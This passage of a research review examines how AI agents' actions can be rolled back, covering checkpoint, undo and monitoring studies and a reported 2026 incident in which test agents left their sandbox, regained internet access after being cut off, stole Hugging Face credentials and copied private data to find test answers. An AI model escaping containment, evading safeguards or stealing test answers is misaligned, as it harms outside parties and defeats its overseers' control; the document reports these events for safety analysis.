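The trusted checkpoint can also contain errors. If the shop backs up its database every night and the agent corrupts 200 rows one afternoon, that night's backup will contain the corruption. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the newest available checkpoint from the newest one that current evidence supports. In its example, checkpoint A holds an approved document, and the later checkpoint B holds an experimental edit that failed a check. Software that restores the newest checkpoint after a crash will resume from B.

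The test used 20 pairs of documents written by a language model. One program restored the newest checkpoint, which was the rejected version all 20 times. The other restored the newest approved checkpoint. In every run of both programs, the model then repaired the restored file and the final document passed its check, so an owner who judged recovery by the final file alone would see no difference between the programs.

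To continue from a supported checkpoint, the agent also needs a permitted next action. If a tool call crashed and may already have sent a payment, the document in A is still sound, but retrying the call might pay twice. Zhang and Liu's system therefore either permits a particular action from a particular checkpoint or stops. They tested it on cases in which it had to continue, cases in which all the evidence had expired, and cases in which an unresolved outside effect ruled out every action. It decided correctly in all 36 runs. The researchers supplied the rules and the evidence, so the result shows that the software followed the rules, not that it can judge for itself which checkpoints to trust.

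They also keep the record of actions outside the state that a rollback restores. A ledger needs this because, if it were stored in the shop's database, restoring an older copy would erase its latest entries.

### Has anyone relied on the result?

Successfully undoing one step can leave the rest of the work inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times from three people's calendars, then sends invitations for one of those times. The first step turns out to have used an out-of-date calendar. Software can roll back that step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list may not include the time they give.

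DART looks for such cases by recording what each step reads and writes. If W(p) is everything step p wrote and R(q) is everything step q read, then q depends on p when the two overlap:

W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅

If q has finished and depends on p, DART refuses to roll back p alone. Yang and colleagues prove that any sound system must do the same unless it also compensates, cancels or rolls back q, because q would otherwise depend on a result that no longer exists.

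In one test, an agent chose a time slot and completed a schedule that used it, and DART then blocked a request to roll back the choice. With the check off, the rollback went ahead and discarded two finished steps. A restore in the style of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, invalidated the same two. Across five kinds of task, DART blocked 12 of 47 attempted recoveries, seven because they would have gone back past an irreversible effect and five because finished work depended on the result being rolled back. By the researchers' checks, all 12 would have been unsafe, and none of the 35 that DART allowed was unsafe.

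People have to review when each step counts as finished and the lists of what it reads, writes and affects. These lists work for steps inside the agent's own software but don't cover what a customer has read or promised. Yang and colleagues fall back on rerunning the whole task, which they describe as always safe but wasteful. Rerunning the shop's migration would not be safe, because it would send the 50 mistaken emails again.

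### Testing an undo from other states

An undo can also fail because its author considered only one starting state. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that modify their own harness, the software around the language model that holds its prompts, tools and settings. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The undo "set the limit to 30" works in that system, but it is wrong in a copy where the limit was 45 or had never been set.

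Their remedy is to record the old value before the change and write an undo that uses the record. If s is the state before the change m, w(s) is the record and r(s) lists any resources that the change opened, the undo u produces

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r(s))

The undo passes if ŝ matches s. Sah and colleagues test this in 50 states. The undo must succeed in all of the first ten and in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden groups. One hidden group contains unusual states, such as a system with unfamiliar settings.

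Of the 600 modifications requested from a language model, 478 improved the agent's abilities. The undo failed the test for 197 of those 478 (41%). Showing the model what had gone wrong and asking it to repair the undo fixed none of them in up to four attempts, while asking for a new undo fixed six.

The main obstacle was the language in which the model had to write the undo. This language had commands for settings, prompts, tools and routing, but none for files, network connections or the order of middleware, the components that process a request one after another. A program that built undos by fixed rules could recover 48 of the 197 changes with these commands. With a richer language, the program recovered 191 and the model recovered 180. Whether a change is inside the recoverable set therefore depends on the undo commands available, just as a car's safe speed depends on its brakes.

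Sah and colleagues also compared their method with simply saving old values, in 300 tasks where later changes had to survive the undo.

| Method | Later change to a different part | Later change to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole system | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only the values that the modification touched | 300 | 159 |
| Run the undo that the model wrote | 243 | 131 |

Restoring the whole copy always fails here because it wipes out the later change. Saving just the affected values beat the model's undo in both columns, and there was no task where only the model's undo worked. An owner should save old values directly when possible, and use a generated undo only where there is no value to save.

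### Five effects and their deadlines

Many recoveries have a deadline. The example below uses invented deadlines for the shop. The agent starts from the checkpoint at 08:00 on Monday and stops at 10:00, leaving five effects behind. One clerk would do all the repairs.

| Effect | Recovery | Deadline | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled a newsletter to 2,000 customers | Cancel it | Monday 12:00, when it goes out | 10 minutes |
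| Ordered 400 mugs | Phone the supplier to cancel | Monday 12:15, when the supplier packs them | 30 minutes |
| Scheduled a payment of £600 | Withdraw it | Tuesday 12:00, when the bank sends it | 15 minutes |
| Deleted 120 product photos | Restore them from the recycle bin | Next Monday 10:00, when the bin empties | 20 minutes |
| Changed 300 prices in an unpublished catalogue | Write back the saved prices | 30 days later at 10:00, when the saved copy expires | 5 minutes |

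Number the effects in order of deadline, and let dᵢ be the deadline of effect i and τᵢ the time its repair takes. A clerk who starts at time t can reverse everything only if, for every i,

t + τ₁ + … + τᵢ ≤ dᵢ

She could start as late as 11:50 if she only had to stop the newsletter, or 11:45 if she only had to stop the mugs. Stopping both takes 40 minutes and has to be done by 12:15, so she must start by 11:35. At 11:40 she can still stop either one, but not both.

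The set shrinks if it includes only the states the agent could have left behind by producing any combination of these effects. Five effects give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the one in which the agent did nothing.

| Time | Combinations still recoverable | Combinations that have just dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 32 | None |
| After 11:35 | 24 | Those with both the newsletter and the mugs |
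| After 11:45 | 16 | The rest of those with the mugs |
| After 11:50 | 8 | The rest of those with the newsletter |
| After Tuesday 11:45 | 4 | Those with the payment |
| After next Monday 09:40 | 2 | Those with the photos |
| After 30 days, 09:55 | 1 | Those with the prices |

The shop has all five effects, so it leaves the set at 11:35 on Monday, even though the agent has done nothing since 10:00 and no customer or supplier has noticed anything yet. A monitor that halts the agent and waits for the owner to come back from lunch would lose the chance to recover. The monitor has to include the time in the state and call the owner early enough for the clerk to finish.

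Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for such a window. Any saved copy that justifies a lower class must come with a period for which the shop will keep it, but Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens when that period ends.

The owner can stop the countdown by inspecting the shop at 11:00 and accepting it as it is. That state becomes the new checkpoint, and the ledger starts again from empty. If the agent has no end date, she would have to do this regularly, because otherwise the ledger only grows. Each time, she also gives up the ability to return to the older state.

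### Effects that the ledger misses

If every entry in the ledger has a working recovery, the owner can still put right everything the agent has done, provided that the checkpoint was sound, the ledger is complete, and the repairs are compatible and can be finished in the time left. Tests can support most of these conditions, but completeness is hard to test because a missing entry leaves no sign in the ledger.

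Suppose that each tool call has a 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible effect that the ledger doesn't record, and that the calls are independent. The probability that the state is still inside the recoverable set after 200 calls is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In the other 63% of cases, the ledger shows no more sign of a problem. A missing entry can make the ledger's set include states that are not recoverable, so the set is an inner approximation only if the ledger is complete. A new checkpoint doesn't help, because the owner would accept the state without knowing about the unrecorded effect.

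At this rate, the agent could make only ten calls before the probability fell below 95%. For it to be 95% after 200 calls, the rate of missed effects would have to be about 1 in 3,900. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an auditor would have to check about 11,700 calls and find no missed effects.

The 0.5% is an illustration, and none of the works above measures the true rate. The result also depends on whether errors are independent across calls, as it does for a monitor's errors when an agent retries. If one run in 200 goes wrong at every call and the others never do, 99.5% of runs stay inside the set.

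Within software that the owner controls, monitoring can catch most effects missing from the declared list. Sah and colleagues compare the whole modeled state before and after each change and trace what the change does as it runs. This method caught the omission in all 300 tests where they deliberately left an effect off the list, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists. But their model excludes outside services and unmanaged programs, where most of the shop's irreversible effects would occur.

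Some actions that look like reading also have outside effects. An agent that visits a web page can pass private data to the site's owner in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi looked at 29 recorded attacks on agents in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that paused the agent only when it was about to write something would have caught 18, so a ledger of writes alone would have had no entry for the harmful action in the other 11. Their own rule, which also pauses outgoing calls once the agent has read data, would have caught all 29.

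### How much useful work falls outside

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rule, which requires approval for any action in classes R2 to R4, to 1,209 recorded runs of office and customer-service tasks without any attack. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have finished without one. A ledger that accepts compensation would interrupt less often because it would let the agent take R2 actions, and an interrupted run could continue if the owner approved. But most of these ordinary tasks contained at least one step that the agent could not have reversed exactly by itself.

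POLAR measures the drawback more directly, because it refuses such steps outright. Before each tool call that changes something, it searches a hand-written table of inverse and compensating actions for a sequence that would undo the call. It scores each step in the sequence from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the table author's confidence in the entry. A compensation scores w·(1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that is below 0.80. With w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.25, a compensation scores 0.71, so POLAR would refuse a booking that could be undone only by that compensation.

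Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis, not a proof, that recovery will succeed. The sequence's score isn't a probability either. If ten steps each score 0.9, the sequence also scores 0.9, but if each step had an independent 90% chance of working, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time.

POLAR was tested with six language models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, where a mistaken booking is hard to reverse. Stronger models often scored lower with POLAR than without it. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the retail ones. The scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, so they don't show whether the restriction is worth a drop in completed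 tasks.

The owner can bring more work inside the set by changing the tools. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding ways to compensate, making actions reversible by default, and putting off irreversible steps. The shop could hold every email in an outbox for 30 minutes before sending it. The agent could then write to customers and stay inside the set until a message is sent, so somebody would have to check the outbox at least every half hour. Every customer would also wait longer for an answer.

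## How well does recovery work in tests and in real incidents?

The shop's effect ledger lists every recovery as if it will work. If a fallback often fails to repair damage properly, the recoverable set is smaller, just as a car with weak brakes can stop in time in fewer situations. A recovery test therefore gives a rough estimate of the set for one means of recovery and one kind of damage.

### Cloud repairs with and without an undo

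Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of language-model agents that repair failures in cloud services without human help. To judge whether a repair has helped, the system gives each state s a severity:

μ(s) = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

A counts the active alerts, V counts the breaches of the service's promised performance, and L counts the machines that are out of order. The weights are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. One agent makes the repairs in batches:

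1. It records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, it keeps the result. Otherwise an undo agent takes the commands back in reverse order.

After any finished batch, severity is therefore no higher than when the system first noticed the failure. In one worked example, an attempt to install a faulty version of some software raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. A successful upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. The guarantee doesn't apply while a batch is running. Chen and colleagues call the states during a batch hidden because other agents don't see them, but in the failed installation, the service's customers still experience a severity of up to 30 until the undo finishes.

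The target set here is "no worse than before", and the fallback is the undo. If a command has no undo, the system refuses it or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The proof also assumes that an undo restores the recorded state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is still a practical challenge when an application keeps its own data or interacts with the outside world.

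They tested three versions of the system with the model GPT-4o on 13 simulated cloud failures.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo each failed attempt, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

The agents' first plan usually failed. Retrying from the state that the failed plan left behind rescued only one more service, while undoing the failed plan before retrying rescued seven. The test covered only thirteen problems, but the difference is large. A plausible explanation is that each failed repair damages the system further, until no plan the model can produce would work.

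The undo only returns the service to the broken state in which the agents found it, though, and the original fault still has to be repaired. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with either of two weaker models, the same system with the same undo repaired only 3 of the 13 failures. The set of states from which the system can return to its starting point is much larger than the set from which it can repair the service, and only the second set depends heavily on the model.

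The result on a second benchmark overstates how well the system recovers. The system solved 9 of the 18 problems (50%), compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent, but it solved eight of the nine by restarting the failing components one by one. This worked because restarting cleared the simulated faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for persistent faults such as a wrong setting.

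Evidence from live services is more limited. *STRATUS* reports results on benchmarks only. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that cloud operators use several other agents in production. The reported figures mostly measure how quickly or accurately these agents diagnose a failure. Every report comes from the operator that built the agent, and none has been independently replicated.

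### Agents that work with a mouse and keyboard

Some agents operate ordinary desktop software by clicking and typing, where nobody has prepared a stack of undo commands. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether such agents can find their own way back to an earlier state. Their test, called RETRACE, needs a definition of "back". Two identical screenshots are not enough, because a hidden configuration file may have changed. They therefore count a state as recovered if it looks like the target state and if the same later actions, started from it, lead to the same outcome. The test has five steps:

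1. An agent carries out a task on a virtual computer, and the researchers keep the recording only if it succeeded.
2. They replay the recorded actions several times and discard any recording that doesn't succeed every time, so that a later failure is unlikely to be bad luck.
3. They pick a point partway through as the target and let the computer drift off course from there, by one step or by five.
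4. The agent gets up to 1, 3 or 10 steps to return to the target.
5. They replay the rest of the original actions. If the task still succeeds and the screen matched the target, the agent has recovered.

Bang and colleagues tested whether five models could return to an earlier state after an error, using tasks from OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. Without an instruction to go back, the agents rarely did. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the comparison, restored the earlier state in fewer than 1% of cases on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had limited success. Telling the agents to restore a given earlier state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models gained the most and models specially trained for computer use gained the least. Bang and colleagues suspect this is because the computer-use models were trained only to move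 forward with tasks. Even with the instruction, the best models often failed to restore the earlier state, though newer models may do better.

An agent that scores low on going back can still finish its work. EvoCUA-32B completed about 55% of the OSWorld tasks in a separate experiment, because many mistakes can be corrected by going forward. The recoverable set for this agent may be quite large if the owner wants a finished task, but it is tiny if she wants an earlier state back. Whoever runs the virtual computer can reset it at any time, so all of these states are recoverable for that person.

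RETRACE can also miss damage that doesn't affect the recorded task. Bang and colleagues motivate their work with an agent that tidies a folder and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. If the rest of the recorded task never opens those files, the replay will succeed and the screen may look right, so the test would count the state as recovered. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues would detect the loss, since it covers everything the agent could have reached. A stricter version of RETRACE could replay several different tasks from the recovered state.

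The researchers compared RETRACE's verdicts with those of 12 human judges. RETRACE matched the judges better than a version without the check on later actions in 63% of comparisons, and better than GPT-5.4 acting as judge in 54%, which is close to even. The human verdicts are an uncertain standard. The judges agreed with each other 82% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement.

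### Does going back help the agent finish?

To measure the value of perfect recovery, Bang and colleagues restored earlier states of tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. They tried returning to the step just before the first error, a random earlier step, and a step chosen by a language model. With only a few attempts allowed, all three beat restarting the task, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

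The gain nearly disappears when the agent itself has to restore the state. The table gives success rates on OSWorld, averaged over two runs, when the agent could pause to recover and then continue.

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Bang and colleagues interpret this as helping models that recover well and hurting models that recover badly. They may be right, but each difference is about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. A separate experiment with Qwen3.5-9B gives firmer support. Over three runs, the model's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when it received the history of its actions up to the target state.

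A recovery attempt can leave an agent worse off if the agent loses track of its state. In one failed task, the agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. After the attempt to return to an earlier state, a terminal window covered the document and the font menu was closed, but the agent tried to scroll through the menu as if it were still open. A monitor that hands control to a weak fallback can therefore push the system out of the recoverable set.

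### Rewinding the world and keeping the lesson

Software can also rewind the environment for the agent. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command that restores any earlier state of a simulated environment. The environments were Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and two text worlds, one of household chores and one of science experiments.

In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner normally makes the puzzle unsolvable, but the rewind command makes every state recoverable. The command alone hardly helped ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct gained at most one percentage point in any of the four environments and lost a little in two. All the agents had a limit of 60 model calls, including those spent on rewinding, so a badly timed rewind left fewer calls for solving the puzzle. The agents also had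 to recognise that they were stuck.

Ye and colleagues therefore trained an agent to decide when to rewind and to write itself a short note about what went wrong. The reward for each note is

progress after the rewind − progress on the abandoned path

so a note earns reward only if the next attempt gets further. In Minesweeper, their agent succeeded in 58.8% of games without rewinding, 63.5% with it, and 95.3% when it could make up to three attempts guided by its notes. The best of the other methods reached 70.8% under the same conditions.

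Minesweeper makes this method look better than it is. A player who hits a mine can rewind and remember where it was, which careful play can't always reveal beforehand. Few jobs in an online shop allow this, because the shop can't test whether an email offends customers and then undo their having read it.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller around an unmodified model. A reviewing model inspects the agent's work at varying intervals, or when the agent asks for a review, and decides whether to roll back. If so, the controller looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle was not yet present, to save as much good work as possible. It then separates what the agent has learned that is still true from what the rollback has made false. For example, if the shop's agent abandons its migration and rolls back, it may keep the knowledge that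 the new database rejects long addresses, but it must drop the belief that 5,000 accounts have already moved.

Yu and colleagues' rollback method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. They also prove that the best result their controller could achieve is at least as good as that of simpler rollback methods. The proof relies on the simpler methods being special cases of theirs, so it doesn't show whether the reviewing model will choose well.

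In both studies, recovery returns the environment to an earlier state but the agent keeps what it has learned, which is an advantage. Outside a simulator, other people also keep what they have learned, so a thief who has copied the shop's customer list still has it after the owner restores the database.

### How rarely rollback reaches outside effects

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments across sessions, and sorts the works by which operations on this stored state each one covers.

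| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieve stored state | 269 |
| Write it | 200 |
| Update it | 127 |
| Audit how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forget it | 66 |
| Roll it back | 27 |

The 27 works on rollback, about 6% of the total, cover three abilities. An agent can revert a fact in its own memory, compensate for a half-finished series of steps, or undo something it has done to the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues don't count these separately, but they say that undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three and that almost certainly fewer than 27 works cover it.

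They attribute the gap to what happens when the agent acts. To make an effect reversible later, the agent has to record at that point which stored information led to it. Popular tests such as AppWorld and τ-bench, which put agents to work in simulated apps and customer service, check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo it if the information behind it turned out to be false. Developers therefore get no credit for making that possible.

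The survey counts published works, and Ding and colleagues call their collection a scoped map rather than a complete census. Even if an agent's designers never mention rollback, its database may support it. The count is better evidence of what researchers study than of what a particular company can repair.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability, agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Two companies then had to repair the damage.

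The incident began inside OpenAI, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July, agents used an internal service that supplies software packages so heavily that it went down. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the service and withdrawn the agents' credentials. The rebuild also unintentionally erased a message board that agents had improvised there to exchange notes. That same day, with the tests running again, agents set up a new board and regained internet access.

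The package service was working on 8 July, but the agents still had the habits that had caused the outage. Because the agents were also part of the state, checking the service alone was not enough to judge recovery. Engineers who design a fallback avoid this problem by choosing a backup set of states that the system can stay in. OpenAI's safeguards could not keep the system in its restored state.

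Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials from machines in four regions, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had rebuilt the affected machines, revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, and begun to replace others as a precaution. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean.

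Hugging Face made these repairs before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines, and OpenAI's staff identified its agents as the cause the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

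In a July statement with later updates, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four services outside the two companies. They used one account to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services and had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved.

| Effect | Repair | Date of repair | What the repair could not restore |
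|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of OpenAI's package service | OpenAI rebuilt it | By 8 July | Up to four days of disrupted work |
| Control of Hugging Face machines | Hugging Face rebuilt them | By 16 July | Secrecy of what the agents had read there |
| Theft of Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them | By 16 July, with more replacements under way | Whatever the agents did with them before then |
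| Access to some internal datasets | None possible | – | Secrecy of the contents |
| Private evaluation data copied into a public dataset | Removing the dataset would stop further copying | – | Secrecy from anyone who had already copied it |
| Use of four accounts elsewhere | OpenAI notified service owners | From late July | Secrecy of what the agents had read in them |

Hugging Face could repair its machines without a complete record of what the agents had done to them. Rebuilding a machine from a trusted copy removes every change, including those nobody has noticed, so it doesn't depend on an effect ledger, which may have missing entries. But it works only for things that have a trusted copy.

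Hugging Face did need a record to learn what the agents had seen and taken. It reconstructed one from a log of more than 17,000 events, with language models doing much of the reading, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's files from an attacker's, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. Recovery depended partly on the ability to investigate, which would have been more limited without that model. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

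OpenAI could not have undone any of this itself. It had no authority to rebuild another company's machines, so even with a perfect record of its agents' actions it could not have met the conditions for exact restoration. A recoverable set computed for the agents from OpenAI's own fallbacks would have excluded every state after 11 July. Many of those states were repairable if Hugging Face's security team is included as a fallback. But nobody running the tests had arranged for that team to be available, and a less capable target might not have noticed the breach.

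The account of damage and repair comes mainly from the two companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but it focuses on how the agents collaborated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its disclosure while it was still working out whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data.

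### Which states were beyond repair?

One might expect most unrecoverable states to arise because information has reached people who shouldn't have it, or because other people have relied on something the agent did. The breach partly supports this. The companies restored services and machines within days, and the lasting damage, apart from lost time, was mostly loss of secrecy.

But the stolen credentials were also disclosed information, and Hugging Face could repair that disclosure. A password is useful only while some system accepts it, so the system's owner can make a stolen one useless. A shop that leaks a customer's home address can't make it useless to a burglar. Disclosure is therefore permanent only when the harm doesn't depend on something the owner controls. Test questions are an intermediate case, because their owner can write new ones, but that takes work.

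The breach did not test recovery after other companies had come to rely on altered files, because Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models. If they had altered a popular one, Hugging Face could have restored the original in minutes, but every company that had downloaded the altered version would have had to find and replace it, along with anything built on it.

The agents' purpose also influenced the result. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents looking for answers read and copy files, so it is unsurprising that the lasting damage was disclosure. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database also causes permanent loss, even though nobody learns a secret or has relied on anything. We can't tell from one breach which kind of permanent loss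 is most common.

The tests can't settle it either. They take place in closed simulators with no outsiders who could learn a secret or rely on a result. Their failures come from weak recovery, such as a repair agent that had no undo or a computer-use agent that never tried to go back. The breach suggests that weak or slow recovery can also lead to permanent disclosure. On 11 July the agents had taken secrets from some of Hugging Face's machines, and the company could still have made those secrets useless by replacing them. By the next day the agents had used their access to reach several clusters and collect many more credentials. Until someone revoked those credentials, the agents could read more and more data, and the damage that no later repair could undo kept growing.
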